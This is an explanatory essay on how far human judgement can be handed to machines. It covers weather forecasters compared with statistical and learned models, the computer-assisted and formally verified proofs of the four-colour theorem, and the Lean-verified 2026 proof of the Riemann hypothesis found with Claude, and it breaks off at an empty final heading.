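Meteorologists often use the Brier score to grade forecasts of the chance of rain. They write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

A score means little until it is compared with that of another forecast. Suppose it rains on one day in four, and a lazy forecaster says "25 per cent" every day. A better forecaster changes the number daily:

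| Day | Outcome | Better forecast | Squared error | Lazy forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rain | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Tuesday | Dry | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Wednesday | Dry | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Thursday | Dry | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | | 0.1875 |

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the two averages:

1 − 0.05 / 0.1875 = 0.73

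The better forecaster's error is 73 per cent smaller than the lazy forecaster's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the lazy one has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. In 1977 the MOS rain forecasts for the western states had a skill of only about 0.25 when compared in a similar way with the local climate, so Snellman thought people had plenty of room to improve on them.

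### Forecasters against an average of models

By 2003 forecasters had less room to improve on the models. Baars, Mass and Albright's *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* compared forecasters with MOS in 30 American cities from July to early November that year. All the cities had a forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather well. The comparison included four versions of MOS, each built on a different numerical model, and the simple average of the four.

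The forecasters' Brier score for rain was 0.094 and the average's was 0.090. With the forecasters as the reference, the average had a skill of 1 − 0.090 / 0.094, or about 0.04. For temperature, the typical error was 2.35 °F for the forecasters and 2.29 °F for the average. These differences are small, but the average took no human effort. The forecasters had smaller temperature errors than any single one of the four versions. Only the average did better, and it benefits because different models' mistakes partly cancel.

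Baars and Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, extended the comparison to a full year, August 2003 to August 2004, at 29 locations. An average of three versions of MOS matched or outperformed the forecasters at nearly every location, and an average that gave more weight to the versions with better records did better still. The forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast period and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

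The forecasters' skill did not extend to all unusual weather. In the earlier study, they were less accurate than the average even on days when the temperature changed by 10 °F or more overnight, with an error of 3.64 °F against 3.48 °F for the average. Sharp changes are common in some seasons, so a statistical formula has many past examples to draw on. It has far fewer examples of temperatures that are extreme for the time of year.

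Snellman was partly right about how forecasters would come to work. In the 2003 data, their errors closely followed those of the averaged guidance, running too cold or too warm at the same times, which the researchers took as a sign that forecasters used MOS extensively. But the forecasters' errors in each direction were slightly smaller, so they evidently knew the guidance's biases and were correcting for them rather than passing the guidance on unchanged.

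### Heavy rain and large corrections

The Weather Prediction Center in Maryland produces national forecasts of rain and temperature, and its forecasters have more models to choose from than most forecasters do. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) examined how much these forecasters, who were their coworkers, improved on the models.

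For rain they mainly used the threat score, which is the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where it was forecast, observed or both. Misses and false alarms both lower the score. They measured temperature forecasts by their average error. They compared the forecasters with single models, and for 2011 and 2012 also with automatic blends of many model runs, corrected for systematic errors.

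| What people forecast | Against single models or MOS | Against the best automatic blend |
|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain in a day, one day ahead | 20–40% better than the US models, 5–15% better than the European model | No clear difference in 2012 |
| Three inches of rain, one day ahead | Much better than some models | No clear difference |
| Three inches of rain, three days ahead | Little or no improvement | No clear difference |
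| Maximum temperature, three to seven days ahead | 4–9% better than MOS | Worse for days five to seven |

On its own, the middle column would support Snellman. At its long-term rate of progress, the main American global model would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters at predicting an inch of rain. The officials who wanted to confine people to the first few hours of a forecast were also wrong about that kind of rain, since forecasters improved on that model as much three days ahead as one day ahead. Over five years, the forecasters also nearly doubled their lead over the European model, perhaps because they were learning when to depart from it.

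Most of this advantage disappears against the blends. The automatic rain forecast also came out about an hour before the human one. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim people were superior, and asked whether their superiority had ended.

Novak and colleagues found the best evidence of remaining human skill in rare, large corrections. When forecasters changed a MOS temperature by only a degree or two, they reduced its error by about 5 per cent. When they changed it by 8 °F or more, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 per cent. This comparison used MOS, so it doesn't show whether large corrections would also have improved the harder-to-beat blend. Automatic blends also did not yet exist for everything the public needs to know, such as wind, cloud and visibility. Novak and colleagues repeated another meteorologist's worry that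 automation might erode forecasters' ability to recognise the rare occasion for a large correction. Researchers have since tested for this kind of loss by experiment in other professions.

Snellman had predicted that forecasts would suffer badly if people dropped out of the process. The Weather Service never removed people from it, so nobody has tested this directly. But forecasts kept improving while the human contribution shrank. By 2012 the Center's seven-day temperature forecasts were as accurate as its three-day forecasts had been in the late 1980s. The yearly scores for its rain forecasts rose and fell almost in step with those of the models.

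### Forecasts learned from past weather

All the automatic forecasts described so far use equations from physics. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, instead uses a neural network that takes the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as input for the next six hours. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model has long been among the best in the world, has run its own learned model, AIFS, operationally since 2025. Once trained, such a model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

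Learned models still depend on physics-based ones. Developers train them mostly on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the weather since 1979 that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to past observations. Most learned models also take their starting conditions from physics-based data assimilation, although the first that work directly from observations are now appearing.

Learned models now often beat physics-based ones at forecasting everyday weather. The open question has been how well they forecast extremes, since record-breaking weather lies outside the data they were trained on. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) describe the first global study of this problem, in which GraphCast and two other learned models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that this result does not prove that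 learned models cannot predict unprecedented weather.

The reason lies in how developers trained these models. A network penalised for the square of its error does best by predicting the average of the likely outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C. The network does best to predict 39 °C, even though there is an even chance of a new record. A physics-based model calculates one possible future, so it might predict 42 °C, which could be either correct or a false alarm.

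In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake for all land except Antarctica in 2022. The figures below are for record heat, forecast one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records it missed | Its forecasts of a record that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora, from Microsoft | 73% | 29% |
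| Pangu-Weather, from Huawei | 82% | 50% |

Which model is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If meteorologists look only at days when a record fell, the physics-based model does best, because its false alarms don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, since a forecaster who predicted disaster every day would look excellent by the same test. Snellman's percentages for low cloud have the same weakness. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that includes false alarms, and the learned models then did better at longer range. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it poorly suits a city where a missed heatwave would kill people. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first corrected each model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes.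 GraphCast then beat the physics-based model on every kind of record in the study.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of likely outcomes. If 10 forecasts out of 50 predict a record, the chance of a record is about 20 per cent. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, again for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned ensembles. In London on 19 July 2022, all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier were too cool.

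The physics-based ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records after the researchers applied a simple statistical correction, similar in principle to MOS. The learned ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms. For record heat three days ahead, their skill relative to the uncorrected ensemble was 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the corrected one.

Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the learned ensembles' advantage grew when heat records were broken by wider margins but shrank for extreme wind. Both groups tested only one year, and neither tested extreme rain. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that learned models fail beyond the historical record, though the evidence against that claim is weaker for wind.

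### The hurricane forecaster's remaining role

In 2005, the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of where storms would go consistently beat every individual physics-based model (Franklin, 2006, *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). In September 2026, the hurricane expert Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts so far that year, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, for the second season in a row. His figures came from the same James Franklin, now a former branch chief at the Center.

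WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that the Center tested the new models with its partners before using them for real decisions. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the Center's forecasters began using them in operations in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's model to some of their standard model averages in 2026. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

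Forecasters are grateful for the model but uneasy about it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said in KJZZ's radio report *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that not knowing why the answers are right "makes us a little uncomfortable". The Center's specialists still blend several models, partly because one model's predicted track can change wildly from one run to the next. Dan Brown, who runs the Center's operations, says specialists matter more than ever.

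Lowry's figures suggest that forecasters who blended DeepMind's storm track predictions with others would, on average, have done better to copy DeepMind's. In 2025 they had good reason to blend, because nobody could know in advance that a newcomer would be the best model of the season. That reason is weaker after a second season, although two seasons contain few storms and the next may differ.

The specialists also do work that average track error doesn't measure. Wallace Hogsett, one of Novak's co-authors in 2014 and now a science officer involved in the Center's testing of AI, says this work includes evaluating new tools and giving the public a coherent account of the risk. Claims about the models' accuracy are worth believing only if someone has done that evaluation.

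### What the weather can settle

Meteorologists could find out where they had become redundant because they forecast the same things every day in thousands of places and learn within days what happened, whatever they predicted. Routine temperature forecasts were among the first to which human judgement stopped adding accuracy. Forecasters were still improving predictions of low cloud in 1976 and of unseasonable temperatures in 2003. A climate model's projection for 2080 cannot be tested this way in time to be useful.

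The check is weaker for rare events, and it is not fully independent of the models. Most of the globe has no thermometer at the exact location, so researchers usually compare forecasts with an analysis or a reanalysis, which are reconstructions of the weather that come partly from a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues found that the two often disagree about records. For 2022, one contained about 623,000 cases of record heat and the other about 796,000, each case being one small area at one time, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When judged against the reanalysis, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage over the physics-based ensemble and did worse on some measures. The researchers then compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles missed 50 to 52 per cent of records and the physics-based one missed 62 to 63 per cent. Without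 the station data, the ranking would have depended on which of the two imperfect reconstructions they used.

Verification also cannot determine what people should do with a forecast, even after decades of accurate ones. People can delegate predicting the chance that a hurricane will hit a town, because they can check the predictions against where storms hit. If a model gives many towns a 30 per cent chance, and storms hit about three in ten of them, its probabilities are sound. Whether to order an evacuation at 30 per cent depends on how many needless evacuations people will accept to avoid being caught by one storm.

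## The four-colour theorem: a proof no one could check by hand

In July 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Francis Guthrie, a recent London graduate, had raised the question in 1852. Countries that touch only at a point, like slices of a pie, do not count as neighbours, and every country has to be in one piece. A good record on past maps, like the records meteorologists keep for their forecasts, could never settle the question, because there are infinitely many possible maps and a single exception would refute the claim. Mathematicians wanted a proof, and expected a competent reader to be able to check it, but Appel and Haken's included calculations that no reader could finish in a lifetime.

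### Kempe's strategy

The strategy came from Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof in 1879. Appel and Haken explain in their popular account that he argued by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries, and four colours would be enough for any smaller map. Mathematicians call that five-colour map a minimal counterexample, and Kempe tried to show that it cannot exist.

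He needed to consider only maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. Let *F* be the number of countries (counting the area outside the map as one), *E* the number of borders and *N* the number of corners. Each border has two ends, so 3*N* = 2*E*. Euler's formula for maps, *F* + *N* = *E* + 2, then gives *E* = 3*F* − 6. Each border belongs to two countries, so the average number of sides per country is:

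2*E*/*F* = 6 − 12/*F*

This is always less than six, so every such map has a country with two, three, four or five sides. Those four possibilities form an unavoidable set, a list of arrangements, called configurations, such that every map contains at least one.

Kempe then tried to show that each configuration on the list is reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample. Erasing one border of a three-sided country merges it with a neighbour, and the smaller map needs only four colours. When the border is restored, the country's three neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for it, and the original map was not a counterexample. The neighbours of a four-sided country may use all four colours, but Kempe showed that swapping two colours along a chain of countries always frees one.

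Kempe's 1879 proof made two colour swaps at once for a country with five neighbours. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that one swap can make the other fail. The proof was short and anyone with the training could read it, yet the mistake had gone undetected for 11 years.

### Finding a set that every map must contain

Kempe's successors looked for larger configurations that they could prove reducible. To show that a list of them was unavoidable, they used discharging, a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, illustrates it with a list of two configurations: a pair of adjacent five-sided countries, and a five-sided country next to a six-sided one.

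Suppose that a map contains neither pair, and no country with fewer than five sides. Give each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*. By the formula for *E*, the charges add up to 6*F* − 2*E* = 12. Each five-sided country has a charge of 1, and all its neighbours have at least seven sides. Let it pass a fifth of a unit to each of them:

- Five-sided countries end with a charge of 0, and six-sided ones stay at 0.
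- A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it needs at least six five-sided neighbours to become positive. Two of those would be next to each other, which the assumption rules out.
- An eight-sided country starts at −2 and can gain at most 8/5. Countries with more sides end up further below zero.

No country has a positive charge, but the total is still 12, which is impossible. So every map must contain one of the two pairs or a country with fewer than five sides.

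Neither pair is reducible, so this list does not prove the theorem. Appel and Haken needed a much longer list and 487 rules for moving charge.

### What people did and what the computer did

To prove that a configuration is reducible, a mathematician must show that every colouring of the ring of countries around it extends to the countries inside, either directly or after some colour swaps. The best-known example is a group of four five-sided countries with a ring of six. Its ring has 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend directly and the other 15 after swaps. The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, and a ring of 14 has 199,291.

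Appel and Haken at first used a computer for discharging as well, and checked its output by hand. By 1975 the program was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies they had not foreseen, which were often cleverer than their own. But improving it further would have meant rewriting large parts of it, so they abandoned it and did the final discharging by hand, which let them change a rule whenever they ran into trouble. They examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries this way, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea.

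The final proof used computers to test more than 2,000 configurations for reducibility, with programs that Appel and Haken had developed with a graduate student, John Koch. The work took 1,200 hours on three machines. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person working 40 hours a week about five years.

Sources give different numbers of configurations, partly because the list kept shrinking. According to Wilson, Appel and Haken's preprint had 1,936, the published proof had 1,482 after they removed repeats, and they later reduced the list to 1,405. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) gives 1,834, which matches none of these.

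The computer's task was delegated in the strict sense, since people had defined reducibility and knew why a successful test established it. Wrongly rejecting a configuration did no harm, because Appel and Haken could look for others to replace it, as they did whenever a test ran longer than 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the machine. Only a false success could damage the proof, whereas a particle detector's trigger can lose a discovery through a false rejection.

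### Checking the proof

Appel was due to leave for France in late July, which left five weeks for checking. His daughter Laurel, who was 13, went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of which she could correct herself. *Kenneth and Laurel Appel, In Memoriam* (2013) quotes Haken's recollection that 50 configurations were missing and that 12 of them failed when Appel tested them. Replacing those 12 exposed two more failures, and all the repairs took five days.

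This reassured Haken more than it worried him. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed the people involved, concluded that the families' checking was crucial in persuading Haken to announce the result. Laurel's brother Andrew, a computer scientist, later explained that the repairs were so easy because there were many suitable reducible configurations, and three or four others could replace a bad one. That is a good reason to believe the theorem is true even if the written proof contains a few mistakes, but it is not a proof.

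The journal's referees were well qualified to find a serious fault. Jean Mayer, in France, worked through the discharging with Appel. Frank Allaire, a Canadian mathematician who had been close to finishing his own proof, refereed the reducibility part. According to Appel and Haken, the referees checked those calculations with an independent computer program.

### Tymoczko's objection and the replies

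The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof required changing the meaning of "proof". He thought a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it themselves. Nobody had done this for the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believed the results because a computer had produced them, and their confidence in the computer came from experience with machines and programs. In Tymoczko's view, this reliance on experience brought an experimental element into mathematics.

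The idea of surveyability appeared earlier in Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of mathematics. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains that for Wittgenstein, people must be able to recognise a proof and reproduce it as the same proof, but it need not be short or easy. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the later dispute with his distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that some of the dispute's supposed problems can be dissolved.

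Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary mathematics contains the same experimental element. Anyone who relies on a long calculation has to believe that whoever did it made no mistakes, and only experience of human calculators supports that belief. The 10,000 neighbourhoods that people examined by hand are an example. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that people worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered about errors in the handwork. This reply counters Tymoczko's claim that the proof was new in kind, but it does not remove the experimental element and, if anything, extends it to more of mathematics.

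Tyler Burge, another philosopher, disputed the inference that knowledge gained by relying on a machine must be experimental. People who learn a theorem from a competent colleague do not normally collect evidence about the colleague's reliability first. Burge held that they are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells them unless they have a reason for doubt, and in 1998 he extended this to computers. If he is right, a person can know the theorem through a computer without basing that knowledge on evidence about the computer. But mathematicians in 1976 had a reason for doubt, because programs often contain mistakes. Burge's argument could not show whether this program was correct, and for that they needed something like Allaire's check.

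The comparison with testimony has another weakness. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) share Hardwig's view that reliance on others should end with a person who understands the result and can answer questions about it. Appel, Haken and Koch largely met this condition. They could explain what their programs did and why a positive result was enough, though they had not followed the individual cases.

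Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. He had a stake in the question because he had worked with Allaire on a rival proof. His argument separates the nature of a truth from how people learn it, so it doesn't settle how much checking is enough. Swart also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem.

### What mathematicians disliked

MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* traces the idea of proof through mathematics and computer science, which *American Scientist* calls closely related but sometimes estranged cultures. Wilson's history, which draws on MacKenzie's interviews, shows that several of the mathematicians' complaints had little to do with whether the theorem was true.

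In August 1976 Haken explained the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Swart remembered the applause as a little warmer. Mathematicians told Albers that they were uneasy about the 1,000 hours of computer time. Some suggested that an error might be buried in the printouts, and Albers suspected that they were hoping for one. They also hoped for a much shorter proof.

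The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He said that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof now, because they would not be the first to prove the theorem. He can hardly have thought that the existing proof was wrong, because then the problem would still have been open.

Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true. It showed that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, but to him its existence looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Appel agreed that clean and elegant proofs would be nicer. A reader who surveys a good proof usually learns why the result holds, and none of the philosophers' replies offered a substitute for that explanation.

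Doubts about correctness also persisted. In the early 1980s rumours of a major error spread, probably because Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, had found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to fix. Appel and Haken published a corrected version as a book in 1989. Wilson reports that nobody has ever found a significant error in the proof.

### A shorter proof and a formal one

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through the original proof and gave up after a week. The computer worried them less than the discharging, which had been done by hand and never independently checked in full. They spent a year finding their own proof by the same general method and published it in 1997. They used programs for both parts because they thought computers were more reliable than people for long, complicated checks. Anyone could run the programs on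 a home computer in a few hours.

But rerunning a program is a weak check. It might reveal a faulty chip, as Nicely's comparison of two computers did, but a programmer's mistake gives the same wrong result every time. The French computer scientist Georges Gonthier therefore set out to prove that part of the new code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. As Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* (2008), the only solution was to formalise the whole theorem, which he and his collaborators did in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq).

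| Proof | Configurations | Who or what checked the discharging | What checked reducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | People | Purpose-built programs |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | Purpose-built programs | Purpose-built programs |
| Gonthier | 633 | Coq | Coq |

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Coq represents a statement as a type, which is a label for a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, Coq treats a proof that every multiple of 4 is even as a function. The function takes a proof that some number is a multiple of 4 and returns a proof that the number is even, so a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4 yields a proof that 12 is even. Coq reports an error if the function is given a proof that 15 is a multiple of 3, because the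 types do not match.

A long proof combines many such steps, and users seldom write them all out. They write a script, and the software fills in the details to produce a complete proof object. A separate, relatively small part of the program, the kernel, then checks this object against the rules of the logic. Mistakes in the software that suggested the steps do not matter, because the kernel will reject an invalid step. The same check works whether the proof is by an expert, a student or an AI system.

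Some configurations involve about 20 million cases, far too many to write out as separate logical steps. Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests for reducibility, and proved that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq checked that proof and then ran the program on each configuration. Mathematicians therefore have a proof that Gonthier's test is correct, whereas in 1976 they had to trust that Koch and Appel had programmed theirs correctly.

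### What a reader still has to trust

The formal proof is about 60,000 lines long, but a sceptic needs to read only a small part of it. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says that about 30 lines define terms such as "map" and "adjacent", and about 200 more define the real numbers. A reader who understands these lines and the theorem's short formal statement can rely on Coq to check the rest.

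Those few lines need careful reading, because Coq would not catch a mistake in them like the zero wrongly allowed in Fermat's last theorem. Gonthier's regions do not include their own borders, so no two regions share a point. He calls two regions adjacent if, once their borders are included, they share a point that is not a corner. If he had forgotten the borders, no two regions would have counted as adjacent, any colouring would have satisfied the definition, and Coq would have accepted a trivial proof.

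Coq also checks only that a conclusion follows from the axioms. If the axioms contradict each other, a user can prove anything. Gonthier thought it questionable whether the real-number axioms in Coq's standard library were consistent with its logic, so he wrote his own and constructed a system of numbers that satisfies them. This shows that his axioms are consistent if Coq's underlying logic is, but it doesn't settle whether that logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

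Finally, the computer has to work properly. Gonthier lists the processor, the operating system, Coq itself and the compiler that translated Coq into machine instructions, and a fault in any of them could make Coq accept a bad proof. But none of them was built for the four-colour theorem, and people use them for so many other jobs that faults are more likely to be found. Coq can also export the proof object for a different program to check, although that program would have to repeat the long calculations, which the object leaves out. Tymoczko's experimental element therefore remains, but it is now mostly in general-purpose tools that many people test.

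Formalising the proof also brought some new understanding. Because Gonthier had to make every step explicit, he looked for simplifications, and he found what he believed was a new way to define which networks can lie flat on a plane. But the proof still depends on 633 configurations. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, published in 1998, a year after he and his colleagues published their own proof, Thomas wrote that the result was "not yet fully understood". Gonthier's formal version made the theorem more certain, but it left open Stewart's question of why such a set of configurations exists.

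## The Riemann hypothesis in 2026: a proof verified before it was understood

Mathematicians had a proof of the four-colour theorem for 29 years before Gonthier used a proof assistant to check all of it. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. In a four-page note he said he had found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A day later the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain all of it.

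### What Riemann conjectured

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. Of the first 100 whole numbers, 25 are prime, but of the first million only about 7.8 per cent are. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected this thinning-out with the zeta function. When *s* is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. His hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

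The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) for every *x* of at least 2,657. For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, well above the actual error. The proof guarantees the limit even for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them. It also proves many results that had depended on the hypothesis being true.

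The newsletter Understanding AI notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. It quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao gave a reason for valuing the problem other than learning whether the hypothesis is true. He said that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve it, or a new connection found between distant fields. In October he guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

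### Who steered and what Claude contributed

The only account of the search is Alpöge's own, which thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length. His timeline begins on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant", an idea that the rival company OpenAI had announced that day, and ends on 16 November. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, after several other approaches.

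Alpöge says that he set the direction. He had noticed two quite different ideas working together in a "toy setting", a much simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote.

His example comes from a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there could not be too many points of a certain kind, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that was zero many times over at each one. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if the degree is 1,000 and each point is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 points. The method's strength comes from this repetition, called multiplicity. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody can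 differentiate a whole number in the same way.

Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would replace one repetition. By Alpöge's account, they got the idea of a chain from the toy problem, and Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

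He acknowledged publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). HeadTopics reports that some of the methods are outside his speciality, and that he wants to work through the whole argument and make it readable.

Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation for it was false. The company's financial interest is no reason to doubt the theorem, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. It does matter for the story of the discovery, which comes from an employee praising his employer's product and which no outsider can confirm. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, who compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" and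 thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities raised the same four questions in their joint statement of 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

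The formal statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function to the library. In ordinary language, the statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) Specialists in Lean and in number theory had examined the wording before anyone had a proof that could exploit an error in it, so they would have had to miss an error like the misplaced zero in Fermat's last theorem.

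Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file that contains the finished proof without the programs that generated it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public record of the checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, one rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched every byte of the original export, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes long. The export matters because Lean is also a programming language, so malicious code in a Lean file could in principle interfere with the program that checks it. The export only lists steps for a checker to accept or reject.

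A library of this size could also contain a theorem that has the right name but states something else. To rule that out, volunteers wrote a small separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the official statement. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, compared that statement with the one Alpöge's library proves and found them identical.

Several independently written programs checked the proof itself. One, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although five first hit a limit on the amount of calculation and passed only after Sutherland raised it. Using several programs is useful because Lean's own checker has contained bugs. As Lean's developers (2026) explained in slides that June, disagreement between independent checkers exposes faults that neither would catch alone. Two of the checkers,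 con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that, assuming ordinary set theory, they cannot accept a false theorem.

The remaining danger was a hidden assumption. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how a Lean user who lacks a proof can type the word "sorry" in its place. This is useful for unfinished work, but here it would have left a gap in the proof. Lean tracks everything a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not rely on a "sorry" or assume the hypothesis. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive statements mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a faulty definition.

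By 22 November, Lean's official checker had accepted every file separately, but two further runs with it were unfinished. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The five theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. They do not cover every wider class of function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

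Human referees have seldom been able to offer this much assurance about a long proof. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99 per cent" sure. Alpöge's proof is far longer but passed a more reliable test within a day.

### How long the proof is

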